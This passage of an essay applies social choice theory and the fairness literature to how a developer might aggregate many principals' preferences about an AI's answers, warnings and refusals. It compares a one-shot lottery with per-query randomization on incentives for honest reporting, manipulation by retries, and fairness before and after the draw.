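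Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* that this cannot happen with linear values. If the outcome is a fixed weighted average of everyone's favorite points, a lie changes only the liar's own point, and she values the new point no more than her true favorite. The proof doesn't apply to the tenth principal because her values are not linear. If they were, she would want warnings always or never, unless she was indifferent.

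### Why the randomness no longer helps

Per-query randomization averages out the chance that was supposed to provide a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so people's reports determine the shares in a practically deterministic way. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved a similar theorem for deterministic choices. If people may have any continuous and convex preferences, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial once the decision has more than one dimension. Preferences are convex when a person who likes two outcomes at least as much as a third also likes any outcome between them at least as much as the third.

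Brandt and colleagues note that the theorem concerns rules whose possible outcomes span at least two dimensions. A mixture of plain answers, warnings and refusals has two, since two of the shares determine the third. A designer could reduce this to one dimension, and so avoid the theorem, by fixing the share of refusals in advance and letting the principals decide only how to divide the rest.

Honest reporting also stays the best strategy if a single draw picks one person and adopts their favorite mixture. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, restate a 2002 theorem about lotteries over a convex set with more than one dimension, such as the set of all mixtures. If preferences are continuous and strictly convex, with one best point, then a rule is strategyproof and respects unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Morimoto (2011) also describes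 this result in *Maximal Domain for Strategy-proof Probabilistic Rules in Economies with One Public Good*.

In the AI case, that means drawing one principal and permanently adopting her ideal mixture. If she wants warnings half the time, the AI still randomizes every answer, but the developer has to draw only once to decide whose mixture it follows. With preferences this varied, the need for honest reports is therefore a reason to prefer the one-shot lottery. This advantage doesn't appear in the linear model, where the two methods are equivalent.

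### Honest ways to choose a share

Neither theorem covers a choice with only one dimension, such as the share of warnings when the only alternative is a plain answer. In that case, honest reporting is still the best strategy if the rule picks the median of the reports, as it was for policies on a line. If the ten ideals are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, the median is 0.8.

But the median can leave a large minority with nothing. Freeman and colleagues give the example of 100 voters who want the whole budget to go to one project and 99 who want it all to go to another. The median gives the first project everything. They also require *proportionality*, which means that when every voter wants the whole budget to go to a single project, each project's share of the budget must match its share of the voters. They prove that, for two options, only one rule that treats voters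 alike and responds continuously to their reports is both strategyproof and proportional.

This *uniform phantom* rule adds evenly spaced imaginary reports to the real ones and takes the median of the combined set. With ten principals, the imaginary reports are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The result is the largest share *q* such that at least a fraction *q* of the principals want *q* or more. A researcher's h-index is defined similarly, as the largest *h* such that *h* of her papers have at least *h* citations. Here *q* is 0.7, since eight of the ten want at least 0.7 but only six want at least 0.8. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) proves that for two projects no truthful rule has a smaller worst-case distance from the mean.

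If people exaggerated under the plain mean, the share would be the same. Suppose the six who want more than 0.7 report 1, the two who want less report 0, and the two who want exactly 0.7 report 0.5. The mean is then 0.7, and nobody can gain by changing her report. A developer might as well use the uniform phantom rule, which produces 0.7 from honest reports, and have the AI add a warning to each answer with that probability. So honest reporting is compatible with randomizing every answer, as long as the developer doesn't set the probability by averaging the reports.

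With three or more policies, separate medians may not add up to one. Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians to make training on human feedback approximately strategyproof, but they assume the developer can adjust each feature of the AI's average behavior independently, which isn't possible with shares that must add up to one. Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by moving all the imaginary reports upward together until the medians add up to one. In one example, three voters propose dividing a budget 0/50/50, 50/50/0 and 90/0/10. Their rule returns 40/40/20, while the mean would be about 47/33/20.

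Their rule is strategyproof if each person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps between the actual shares and her ideal ones. Zhou's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a much wider range of preferences. If people judge mixtures differently, lying can help them again. Brandt and colleagues consider someone who judges a mixture by the option that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share. Suppose she wants 80/20/0 and another person wants 80/0/20. If both report honestly, the rule returns 60/20/20, and the smallest fraction is 75%. If she reports 82/18/0 instead, the rule returns 62/18/20, and that fraction rises to 77.5%.

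They also prove that with more than two options, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and proportional if dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps. If people instead judge a mixture by its worst-served option, the rule that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities achieves all three. But that measure fits some principals badly. Under it, someone whose ideal share of refusals is zero would mind refusals only because they displace answers she prefers. A designer would have to know how people judge mixtures before choosing a rule to keep them honest, and people might misreport that too.

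### A fair share for each person

Honesty can conflict with other goals even when everyone's values are linear. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study people who simply like or dislike each option and want the options they like to get as large a total share as possible. Their results cover both lotteries and time shares. A rule gives *n* people their *fair share* if each likes the outcome at least 1/*n* of the time. They cite a 2005 theorem by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong that no rule can be efficient before the draw, be strategyproof and guarantee everyone a fair share. According to Brandt, in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*, with at least four options and six people, this remains impossible even if the rule only has to give some share to at least one option each person likes.

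Several rules achieve two of the three.

| Rule | What it does | Efficient | Strategyproof | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Uses only the options that the most people like | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional utilitarian | Gives each person an equal portion, which goes to the most widely liked of the options she likes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Maximizes the product of everyone's utilities | Yes | No | Yes |
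| Egalitarian | Raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the next lowest | Yes | No | Yes |

The conditional utilitarian rule is a version of random dictatorship for people who find several options acceptable. Suppose that of the 100 principals, the 45 accept plain answers or warnings, the 35 accept only warnings, and the 20 accept warnings or refusals. Warnings are the only option everyone accepts, so each person's portion of the probability goes to warnings, and the AI always adopts the compromise that random dictatorship missed.

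In this case the rule is also efficient. Aziz and colleagues show that it is always efficient when there are three or fewer options, or when the options lie on a line and each person likes an unbroken stretch of it. A scale from permissive to cautious might well meet the second condition. In other cases, the losses can be large. Their bound implies that no other mixture could give everyone more than about 3.7 times as much utility with 1,000 people, or about 34 times as much with a million. These are worst cases, and the rule did well in their simulations with small groups.

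The more serious difficulty is that people rarely like all acceptable options equally. In the earlier example, the 45 people valued a plain answer at 1 and a warning at 0.9. If one of them claims to accept only plain answers, her share of the mixture goes to plain answers, and the value she gets from the mixture rises from 0.9 to 0.901. If everyone in the two outer groups claims to accept only their favorite, the result is 45% plain answers, 35% warnings and 20% refusals. This is random dictatorship again, and all 100 people are worse off than if everyone had reported honestly.

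Under the egalitarian rule, people can gain by lying even when they simply like or dislike each option. In an example from *Fair mixing*, one person likes *a* and *b*, another likes only *b*, and a third likes only *c*. The rule divides the time equally between *b* and *c*, so the first person is satisfied half the time. If she claims to like only *a*, each option gets a third of the time, and she is satisfied two thirds of the time because she still enjoys *b*. The lie would not benefit her if the organizers could exclude her from *b*, as a club can exclude people from meetings they said they couldn't attend. An AI could do the same with answers that matter only to the person who asked, but it couldn't exclude her from the effects of its answers to other people.

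### Asking again

Users can also manipulate the lottery after the principals have reported. If the AI makes a fresh draw for every answer, a user who dislikes one answer can ask again to get a new draw, which a one-shot lottery doesn't allow. A type of answer with probability 0.2 appears at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and in eleven tries with probability of about 0.91.

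Like repeated requests for the confidential document, retries favor the principals who want the AI to answer, because nobody can take an answer back once the user has read it. If every user is willing to try five times, the AI would have to refuse each try about 72% of the time to leave 20% of users without an answer. Anyone who asked only once would then face that 72% chance of refusal, far above the 20% target.

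Retrying can make even principals with linear values misreport. In the ordinary lottery, a principal who valued refusals at 1, warnings at 0.9 and plain answers at 0 lost slightly by naming warnings instead of refusals. But if users keep asking until they get an answer, her vote for refusals only makes some of them ask again. In that case, 43.8% of final answers have warnings and the rest are plain. Naming warnings raises that share to 44.4%, so she gains about 0.006 by lying. Honesty is her best strategy again only if the developer prevents retries from producing a new draw, for example by fixing the draw for each user.

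### Choosing the questions and revising the reports

Users also decide what to ask. Suppose half of the principals would let the AI write a fake product review but not post one, and the other half would let it post any text a user supplies but not write a fake. Under a single draw, a user gets help with only one of the two steps. With a draw per query, she has a one-in-four chance of getting both on the first attempt, and with retries she will almost certainly succeed. The AI then helps with the whole job, which no principal would allow.

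If the developer replaces the draws with one compiled model, users may also influence the answers that other people get. The developer fits that model to the average over all expected queries, and may estimate this average from past traffic. In the earlier example, half of the queries offered one extra unit of caution and half offered two, and the compiled model gave the more cautious response to 62% of the two-unit queries. If users sent enough one-unit queries to make up 90% of the traffic, a refitted model would give the more cautious response to about 67% of the two-unit queries, even though no principal had changed her report.

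A single draw encourages honest reporting only if the result is final. Suppose 80 principals want plain answers, 20 want refusals, and a majority can order a new draw. The 80 will keep ordering new draws until one of them wins, so the 20 lose their one-in-five chance and the lottery becomes majority rule. With more than two policies, majority rule brings back the incentives to misreport that the lottery was meant to remove.

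Under per-query randomization, principals may reasonably expect to revise their reports as they see how the AI behaves, but the chance to revise makes exaggeration easier. The principal who wants warnings on half of the answers can see that the AI gives them on 77%, so she no longer has to guess which way to lie. If all ten principals can keep revising, the only share of answers with warnings at which nobody wants to change her report is 70%, and at that point most of them report 0% or 100%.

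After a one-shot draw, the winner has no reason to revise her report, since the AI already does what she wants. But if she can still revise it and the others know who she is, they have a strong reason to bribe or pressure her. Under per-query randomization with 100 principals, bribing any one of them would change only about one answer in a hundred.

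## Which method is fairer, before the draw and after it?

Before the draw, the two methods are equally fair, because every principal has the same chance of deciding any given answer. After the draw, per-query randomization is usually fairer to people who care about all of the AI's answers, since each side gets its way some of the time. But a one-shot lottery treats everyone who asks the same question alike, which per-query randomization does not. Economists and philosophers have long disputed how much weight to give fair chances as opposed to fair results.

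### A prize for Ann or Bob

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, assumed that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society respects any preference all its members share. From these assumptions he derived that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the weights are equal, only the total matters, regardless of how it is divided among people.

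In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's rule with an example in which a prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it, either goes to Ann or is awarded to Ann or Bob by a coin toss. The expected total is 1 either way, so the two options rank equally under Harsanyi's rule. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", and concluded that society should not rank prospects by expected utility. Mongin and Pivato trace the example through the later literature in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates it with two policies instead of a prize, which is closer to the case of a shared AI, where the loser has to live with the winner's choice.

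Harsanyi replied that Ann and Bob might each have been born as the other, so a "great lottery of life" has already given them equal chances and a coin flip adds nothing. Critics answered that a lottery over who someone is differs from a lottery over what they get, and that a fair-minded judge may care more about the second. Harsanyi's reply would also let a developer install Ann's values without a coin flip, on the grounds that Bob could have been Ann. Bob has little reason to be satisfied with this, since he already knows which person he is. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi's approach treats people equally before they know their positions but does not rule out extreme inequality afterwards.

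### Four arrangements compared

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, illustrates the dispute with three arrangements for Ann and Bob. The results of each arrangement depend on which of two equally likely events occurs, labeled heads and tails in the table below. The table adds the proportional mixture as a fourth row. Suppose Ann wants plain answers and Bob wants refusals. Each assigns a value of 1 to getting their preferred response every time, 0.5 to getting it half the time, and 0 to never getting it.

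| Arrangement | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected total | Lower of the two expected utilities | Expected value of the lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A toss picks the winner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each gets half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns use the same numbers but take the average and the minimum in a different order. An ex ante egalitarian works out each person's expected outcome, then takes the lower of the two. An ex post egalitarian finds the worse-off person's outcome after heads and after tails, then averages the two. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) makes the same distinction for choosing the site of a shared facility, where the largest expected cost to any one person can differ from the expected value of the largest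 cost.

Harsanyi's total is the same in every row. The toss scores the same as the row where both win or both lose on the ex ante measure, and the same as a certain win for Ann on the ex post measure. Fleurbaey's intuition is that each of his three rows is better than the one above it, so neither measure reproduces his full ranking.

The second row is the one-shot lottery, and the fourth is the result of per-query randomization over many answers of equal weight. The third row isn't possible when people want opposite things. Per-query randomization gives Ann and Bob the same chances as the lottery and fairer results, so they can prefer it without first deciding whether Diamond was right. Some economists have combined the two measures, and their approach also ranks per-query randomization above the lottery. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, the four rows score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 under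 a rule of this kind.

The mixture can also remove conflicts between the measures. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare an arrangement that always gives one person 3 and the other 1 with a coin toss that gives the winner 4 and the loser nothing. The toss has fairer chances, since each person can expect 2, but either result is more unequal than 3 and 1. Adler and Sanchirico give priority to results: "Policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects." But if the toss is repeated many times for small stakes, each person ends up with about 2, so repeated tossing is fairer by both measures.

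Judging fairness by chances alone can give odd results. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a change in climate that will either help people at extreme latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Both outcomes are far more unequal than the present, but an ex ante egalitarian may call the change harmless because nobody's expected utility falls. Fleurbaey proposes replacing each possible outcome with the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averaging those levels.

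One version of his formula averages the square roots of the utilities and squares the answer. A result of 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob is then worth only 0.25. Suppose that the alternative to a one-shot lottery is a clumsy compromise worth 0.45 to each of them. The lottery offers each a higher expected utility, 0.5, but by Fleurbaey's formula both of its possible results are worse than the compromise. The mixture, at 0.5 each, is better than either. (It ties with the row where both win or both lose. Mongin and Pivato print it as strictly better, but the formula they give scores both at 0.5.)

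### Why not toss again?

Suppose Ann has won the toss but hasn't yet received the prize. Her win is now certain, as in the first row of the table. If a toss is fairer than a certain win for Ann, fairness seems to require a second toss, and then a third. The economist Peter Hammond took this as a reason to judge by results. His argument assumes that a decision-maker should stick to her plans and consider only what can still happen.

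In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) considers a group that will face one of two problems, chosen by chance, and can agree on a plan before or after it learns which. Suppose the timing must not affect what anyone can expect, and the group never passes up an option that is better for everyone. Myerson showed that the group must then maximize a weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi held. His second theorem weakens the timing condition, requiring only that nobody expects to lose by agreeing early, and adds that removing options the group would not have chosen must not change its choice. The group can then either maximize such a sum or equalize people's gains. Anyone who finds maximizing the sum unfair must therefore accept that timing can matter.

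Whether we judge fairness before or after the draw matters a great deal for a one-shot lottery, because the sides have equal chances beforehand but one side has won completely afterward. It hardly matters for per-query randomization over a thousand answers, because each side's share of the answers ends up close to its chances.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered the objection in 1992 by letting decisions depend on the past, so once Bob has had his chance, fairness doesn't require another toss. Their formula for social welfare can include the product of people's expected utilities as well as the sum. In a simple version that adds the two, a certain win for Ann scores 1 and a toss scores 1.25.

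Fleurbaey was more skeptical in 2006. He argued that if a device already has the winner's name written on it, an impartial judge who reads the name has no reason to care whether it is Ann's or Bob's, so it shouldn't matter if the name is illegible. A coin about to be tossed is much like that device, because its starting conditions determine how it will land. The toss creates only the illusion that either can win. Fleurbaey therefore sees no difference between the first two rows if Ann's certain win came from an earlier toss.

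He still found it hard to believe that such a common concern has no basis, and offered two explanations. One is that hope has value while it lasts. If a person's welfare is the average of what she expects at first and what she finally gets, the loser of a toss has 0.25, while Bob in the first row has 0. Later tosses are then better because people hope for longer, which Fleurbaey doesn't find absurd. A one-shot lottery for an AI does badly by this standard because the draw comes at the start of a long period. With per-query randomization, people can keep hoping because the next answer is always undecided.

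The other explanation is that a toss rules out favoritism. It assures Bob that Ann did not win because she is "the niece of the king's butler". With AI, the corresponding fear is that the developer will install its own values, and a fair draw guards against that whether the draw is held once or a million times.

Per-query randomization repeats the toss, but the original objection doesn't apply because each toss determines a new answer and leaves earlier results unchanged.

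### Equal claims

In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a good when there isn't enough for everyone. According to Piller's reconstruction in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the theory Broome developed starts from *claims*, which are duties owed to a particular person to give her some good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, but it doesn't require satisfying them at all. If two people have equal claims to one prize, the perfectly fair course is to give it to neither.

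A lottery is therefore second best. It gives the claimants equal chances but treats them unequally, because only one of them gets the good. A lottery makes sense when the benefit of giving the good to somebody outweighs the unfairness of leaving somebody out. Piller mentions children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than go on an outing that a sibling won in a draw. On Broome's theory, they are right that staying at home is fairer, though their parents may reasonably decide that an outing matters more.

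On this view Ann and Bob should clearly prefer the mixture, which partly satisfies each claim, while the toss offers only a chance of satisfaction. The mixture also avoids a doubt that *Rational Bargaining* (2026) raises about lotteries. If the randomizing device might destroy the prize, the sum-plus-product formula would accept a risk of up to about 17% for the sake of a fair toss. *Rational Bargaining* suggests that no risk is worth accepting, because only one person can end up with the prize whatever method is used. This reason doesn't apply to an AI's answers, which two people can share.

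Withholding the good from everyone is harder to arrange. If the AI declines every contested question, it favors Bob's side, because Bob wants it to refuse.

The two methods are also harder to compare for fairness when the two sides differ in size. If 80 of 100 principals want plain answers and 20 want refusals, each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being drawn under either method, but a member of the larger group can expect to get her way 80% of the time and a member of the smaller group only 20%. To satisfy both groups equally, the AI would have to refuse half the time, which would give each of the 20 four times as much influence as each of the 80.

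Broome's theory cannot settle which kind of equality matters until someone decides what the principals have claims to. Piller points out the same gap in medicine, where a claim to treatment and a claim to a reasonably long life have different implications for old people. Both methods exactly honor a claim to an equal say, but neither exactly honors a claim to equal satisfaction. It is also not obvious that anyone has a claim, rather than a wish, about how an AI answers a stranger's question.

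### When repeated draws do not even things out

The fourth row of the table assumes that many answers of similar weight affect the same two people. A person who asks one important question and never returns still faces the same gamble under both methods.

For people like her, the one-shot lottery is more equal. Suppose two users each ask once, and both want a plain answer. With a single draw, there is an 80% chance that both get one and a 20% chance that neither does. With separate draws, there is a 64% chance that both get one, a 4% chance that neither does, and a 32% chance that one gets an answer and the other is refused. The single draw puts the two users in the table's third row, where they win or lose together. So per-query randomization evens out results between principals who hold opposite views, but it sometimes treats like-minded users differently.

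Some people would nevertheless prefer the separate draws, because they dread a result in which everybody loses. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney observed in 1980 that many people would prefer one certain death to an even chance of two deaths or none, which is the opposite of the choice that favors equality after the event. Fleurbaey suspects that this preference rests on an illusion. A one-in-*n* chance that *n* people all gain $10 seems fairer than a certain $10 for one of them, and he sees no reason to judge losses differently. He allows an exception where losing everyone at once causes further harms, as when a whole population dies and leaves no descendants. A shared AI could plausibly fall under that exception if its bad answers would do more damage together than scattered among better ones.

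Repeated draws also even things out less when a few answers account for much of what is at stake. If one of ten answers matters as much as the other nine together, whoever wins it gets 75% of the total value on average, and the loser has a fair complaint even though the chances were equal.

Averaging doesn't help a minority with intense feelings, because the odds in the draw don't depend on how strongly people feel. Broome's principle of proportion suggests giving stronger claims better chances, but then people would have a reason to exaggerate them.

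### Fair chances and fair results together

Research on dividing goods offers a way to handle unequal stakes and, in part, intense feelings. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Aziz, Freeman and colleagues start from the fact that different lotteries can give people identical chances, which leaves the designer free to choose among them. If two people each have a 50% chance of getting each item, one coin toss could award everything to the winner, or the lottery could pick from several divisions that each give both people something.

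Their standard before the draw is *envy-freeness*, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's prospects. After the draw, exact equality is often impossible, so they require only that one person's envy of another would disappear if a single item were removed from the other's bundle. They prove that some lottery always meets both standards. To find it, their algorithm simulates people eating the items at equal speed, each starting with her favorite and moving to the next best when it runs out. The fraction of an item that a person eats becomes her chance of getting it. The algorithm then splits the process into rounds in which each person eats one item's worth, and searches for divisions that give each person one item per round.

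In one of their examples, two people divide four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first person | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Value to the second person | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Both people begin with item 1 and eat half of it each. The first person then eats item 2 while the second eats item 3, and they share item 4. The resulting lottery has two equally likely divisions. Either the first person gets items 1 and 2 and the second gets 3 and 4, or the first gets 2 and 4 and the second gets 1 and 3. In the first division, the second person's two items are worth only 7 out of 100 to her. This still meets the standard because her envy would vanish without item 1, so the standard is a weak guarantee when one item holds nearly all the value.

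A second algorithm accounts for how strongly each person values the items by maximizing the product of the two people's expected values. It gives the first person items 2, 3 and 4 for certain and a one-in-six chance of item 1, which otherwise goes to the second person. The first person's expected value is 50, the same as from a half chance of every item, while the second person, who has one overriding interest, gets 75 instead of 50. But the guarantee after the draw is weaker, since one time in six the second person gets nothing. Maximizing the product also gives people reasons to misreport their preferences, as it does when a group divides time between shared options.

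Aziz and colleagues also prove that some combinations are impossible. Suppose one person values four items at 7, 1, 1 and 1, and another values them at 4, 2, 2 and 2. If the chances must be free of envy whatever numbers lie behind the two rankings, the second person has to get the most valuable item half the time. Whenever she does, the limit on envy requires the first person to get at least two of the others. The first person would then gain by trading two of those for the most valuable item, and the second would lose nothing. So in this example, no lottery can offer chances that are fair in this strong sense while also limiting envy afterwards and leaving no such trade unmade. The paper leaves open whether all three are possible when the chances need only be free of envy for people's actual values.

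These algorithms require a complete list of items in advance, while an AI has to answer questions as they arrive. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) studies the harder case in which items appear one at a time and each must be given to somebody immediately and permanently.

Chen and Long find that independent draws, the counterpart of per-query randomization, do poorly in the worst case. They measure what each person receives, plus one item she missed, as a fraction of an equal share of the total value as she sees it. For the worst-off person, the fraction that independent draws guarantee on average shrinks toward zero as the number of people grows. Their own method guarantees about 0.38 in large groups without changing anyone's chances. It passes each item along a line of people, and each person takes exactly one of every *k* items of similar value that reach her. The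 method keeps a separate count for each person and each size of value, which prevents long runs of bad luck on valuable items. But no method for this setting can limit envy to one item with a probability above (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of people. That limit is 75% for two people and close to 50% for many.

These results apply almost directly to two principals who disagree about every answer. Each answer is a prize that only one of them can win, so an AI could track who has won the important questions and balance the draws accordingly. It would have to judge how much each question matters to each principal, which the theorems take as given. The lesson about trades also applies. If Ann cares most about medical questions and Bob about political ones, giving them an equal chance on every question leaves both worse off than letting each decide the topic they care about more.

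The analogy fails with 100 principals because people who agree all win together. One refusal satisfies 20 people at once, and no principal owns a bundle of answers that another could envy. Guarantees for individuals also become very weak, since an equal share is 1% and the 20 already get far more. They would want a guarantee for groups, under which a fifth of the principals can count on about a fifth of what is at stake. Electing a committee is a closer model, since everyone has to live with the same members. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* points to work on committee elections that combines fair chances for groups before the draw with fair representation in whatever committee results. Aziz and colleagues named voting and public decisions as the next problems to study.

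## Would those who lose have reason to accept the result?

People who lose a draw have the most reason to accept it if they could live with every possible result, trust that nobody rigged it, and will get another chance. Those who lose a one-shot lottery get no other chance. Per-query randomization gives them a new chance with each query, but an individual user can hardly check the draws, and she may find "your question went to the other side" a poor explanation for a refusal.

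### Equal claims and permanent minorities

The English city of Brighton and Hove faced considerable public outcry when it allocated school places by lottery. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defends the practice. He argues that when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, a lottery is better than an auction because it keeps out unjust influences. The political theorist Peter Stone has also defended lotteries as just.

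Unlike a school place, which goes to one child, an AI's values affect everybody. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extends the defense to collective decisions. Everyone votes, and one randomly chosen vote settles the matter, a procedure also called random dictatorship. He argues that democracy requires decisions to respond to people's wishes, and that political equality requires everyone to have an equal chance of influence, but that neither requires the majority to win. If five of nine voters always vote together, majority rule gives the other four no influence.

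In one of his examples, three quarters of a society care only about saving money and one quarter care about beauty and the environment. They face four decisions, on things like street cleaning and tree planting. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all four. Tossing a coin for each decision would give the smaller group two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Drawing one person's vote at random for each decision would give them one on average.

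Saunders thinks a lottery suits conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible and the same minority would otherwise keep losing. Where majorities shift from issue to issue, he thinks majority rule may well be better, because a lottery often satisfies fewer people.

The 20 principals who want refusals are a permanent minority of the kind Saunders has in mind if contested questions always divide people in the same way. A one-shot lottery gives them a chance of winning, but it makes everyone who loses a permanent loser. With the 100 principals split 45, 35 and 20, the draw permanently shuts out 55, 65 or 80 of them, while a simple vote for the most popular policy would have shut out 55. Saunders's answer to a minority that has been unlucky so far is that it has a real chance of winning the next vote. The AI's developer can tell the losers the same about the next query under per-query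 randomization, but not under a one-shot lottery.

### Should reasons decide instead?

The philosopher David Estlund objects that fairness alone can't give a decision authority. Flipping a coin between two laws would be perfectly fair to the people who disagree about them, yet hardly anyone thinks laws should be made that way. A vote's authority must therefore depend on something besides fairness, and Estlund thinks this includes a tendency to reach good decisions.

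Saunders agrees that fairness isn't enough, but replies that drawing a vote differs from flipping a coin between options, because the result is always something a person deliberately chose and an option's chances rise with every person it persuades. He considers the political theorist David Miller's objection that if discussion moves opinion from an even split to 75 against 25, the draw may still pick the side that lost the argument. Saunders answers that majority rule can also pick the less persuasive side. If discussion moves opinion from 90 against 10 to 60 against 40, the smaller side was clearly more persuasive. It still loses under majority rule, but the lottery raises its chance of winning from 10% to 40%.

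This reply works better for disagreements about values than about facts. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a ten-day fast is dangerous for a certain patient, and that their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but a randomly chosen person will be right only 60% of the time. Saunders likewise excludes purely factual disputes. For an AI, that would mean settling the medical facts first and drawing lots only over the disagreements that remain, such as how far to let adults take risks with their own health. Principals' ballots will not fully separate facts from values, however, since someone may favor refusals because she overestimates the danger.

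### Electing legislators by lot

The name "lottery voting" comes from *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984), which proposed the method for elections in the United States, mainly as a thought experiment. Voters in a district cast ballots as usual, then an official draws one ballot at random, and the candidate named on it wins. Each candidate's chance of winning equals their share of the vote, so a candidate with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of taking the seat.

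In a single district, lottery voting is a gamble. Over many districts the luck tends to even out, and the legislature comes to resemble the electorate. Amar's example is a party with 5% support in each of 100 districts. In ordinary elections it would win no seats. Under lottery voting it can expect five, with about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight and less than a 0.6% chance of winning none. The result is even more predictable if the party's supporters live close together, and if they were the only voters in five districts, it would always win exactly five seats. The governing party also couldn't reduce a rival's expected number of seats by redrawing the map, provided the districts had equal numbers of voters.

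Amar rejected lottery voting for two other purposes, one of which was choosing a governor. A single person can't be a cross-section of the public, and a single draw can't average out luck. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, a legislature of fifty would have about one eccentric, who can do little harm. The same votes would give a 2% chance of an eccentric governor, who could paralyze the state.

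The other was voting on issues. The losers could propose the same bill again the next day and hope for a luckier draw, so the law might keep changing. Amar thought it would be folly to forbid this, because circumstances change and a community sometimes needs to reconsider. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since somebody would have to decide how much an old proposal must change before it counts as new. Elections avoid the problem because they happen at fixed intervals. Amar's legislature would therefore be chosen by lot but pass laws by majority vote.

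Each of these objections applies to one of the two ways of choosing an AI's values. A one-shot lottery is like electing a governor for life by a single random draw. Per-query randomization spreads the luck over many draws, as filling a very large legislature by lottery would, but each draw decides an issue, and a user who dislikes the answer can resubmit the question in seconds.

Per-query randomization also lacks the safeguard against eccentrics in Amar's scheme. His legislators debate and vote, so an eccentric 2% would lose to the other 98%. Under per-query randomization, the principal whose ballot is drawn decides the answer alone. If 2% of principals have an eccentric policy, the AI will follow it in about 20,000 of every million answers.

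To copy the legislature more closely, the developer could draw a panel of principals and let it vote. If a fifth of a large population wants refusals and the developer draws 25 people, the chance that most of the panel wants refusals is about 1 in 2,700. This nearly eliminates the gamble, but it also brings back majority rule, so those who want refusals would almost never get one. Amar accepted that minorities might be outvoted in the legislature, but hoped that their representatives would influence colleagues whom they could not reach as neighbors. A panel might offer something similar if its members met and argued, but not if they only filled in forms.

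Amar also worried that people would vote for themselves, hoping to win the office. With an AI the temptation is worse, because a principal could ask for a system that serves her interests above everyone else's. Amar suggested drawing only from ballots for candidates with more than, say, 1% of the vote, and Saunders suggests a threshold of about 10% for policies. Either would exclude a would-be tyrant with a single supporter. But a threshold also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If a policy needs ten supporters among the 100 principals and has only nine, those nine ballots are left out of the draw, and each of the nine would do better naming a more popular second choice.

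### Fair but inappropriate

Many people disapprove of lotteries even when they can see no better way to decide, though philosophers may approve of them. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked Dutch students about two patients who needed the only free place in intensive care. One was an old woman and the other a young man who had caused the accident that injured them both. Some students judged whether the reasons for saving one patient were stronger than those for saving the other. Others chose whom to save, with the option of tossing a coin. The table also includes a version that asked what would be fairest, and three other decisions.

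| Decision | Judged the reasons equally good | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intensive care place | 59% | 17% |
| The same, when asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Who gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap between the columns disappears when little is at stake, and it also depends on the wording. When Keren and Teigen proposed settling the intensive care case by coin, 30% agreed. The figure was 67% for "a random device" and 78% for giving both patients an equal chance. However, another group ranked the coin the fairest of four random methods. People apparently approve of equal chances but dislike the act of randomizing that provides them.

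In the kidney case, students found a coin toss more acceptable when they had reason to suspect the doctor of bias. They rated it 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, and about 5.5 when one patient was the doctor's relative. A random draw may therefore be easier to justify for a developer the public distrusts than for one it trusts.

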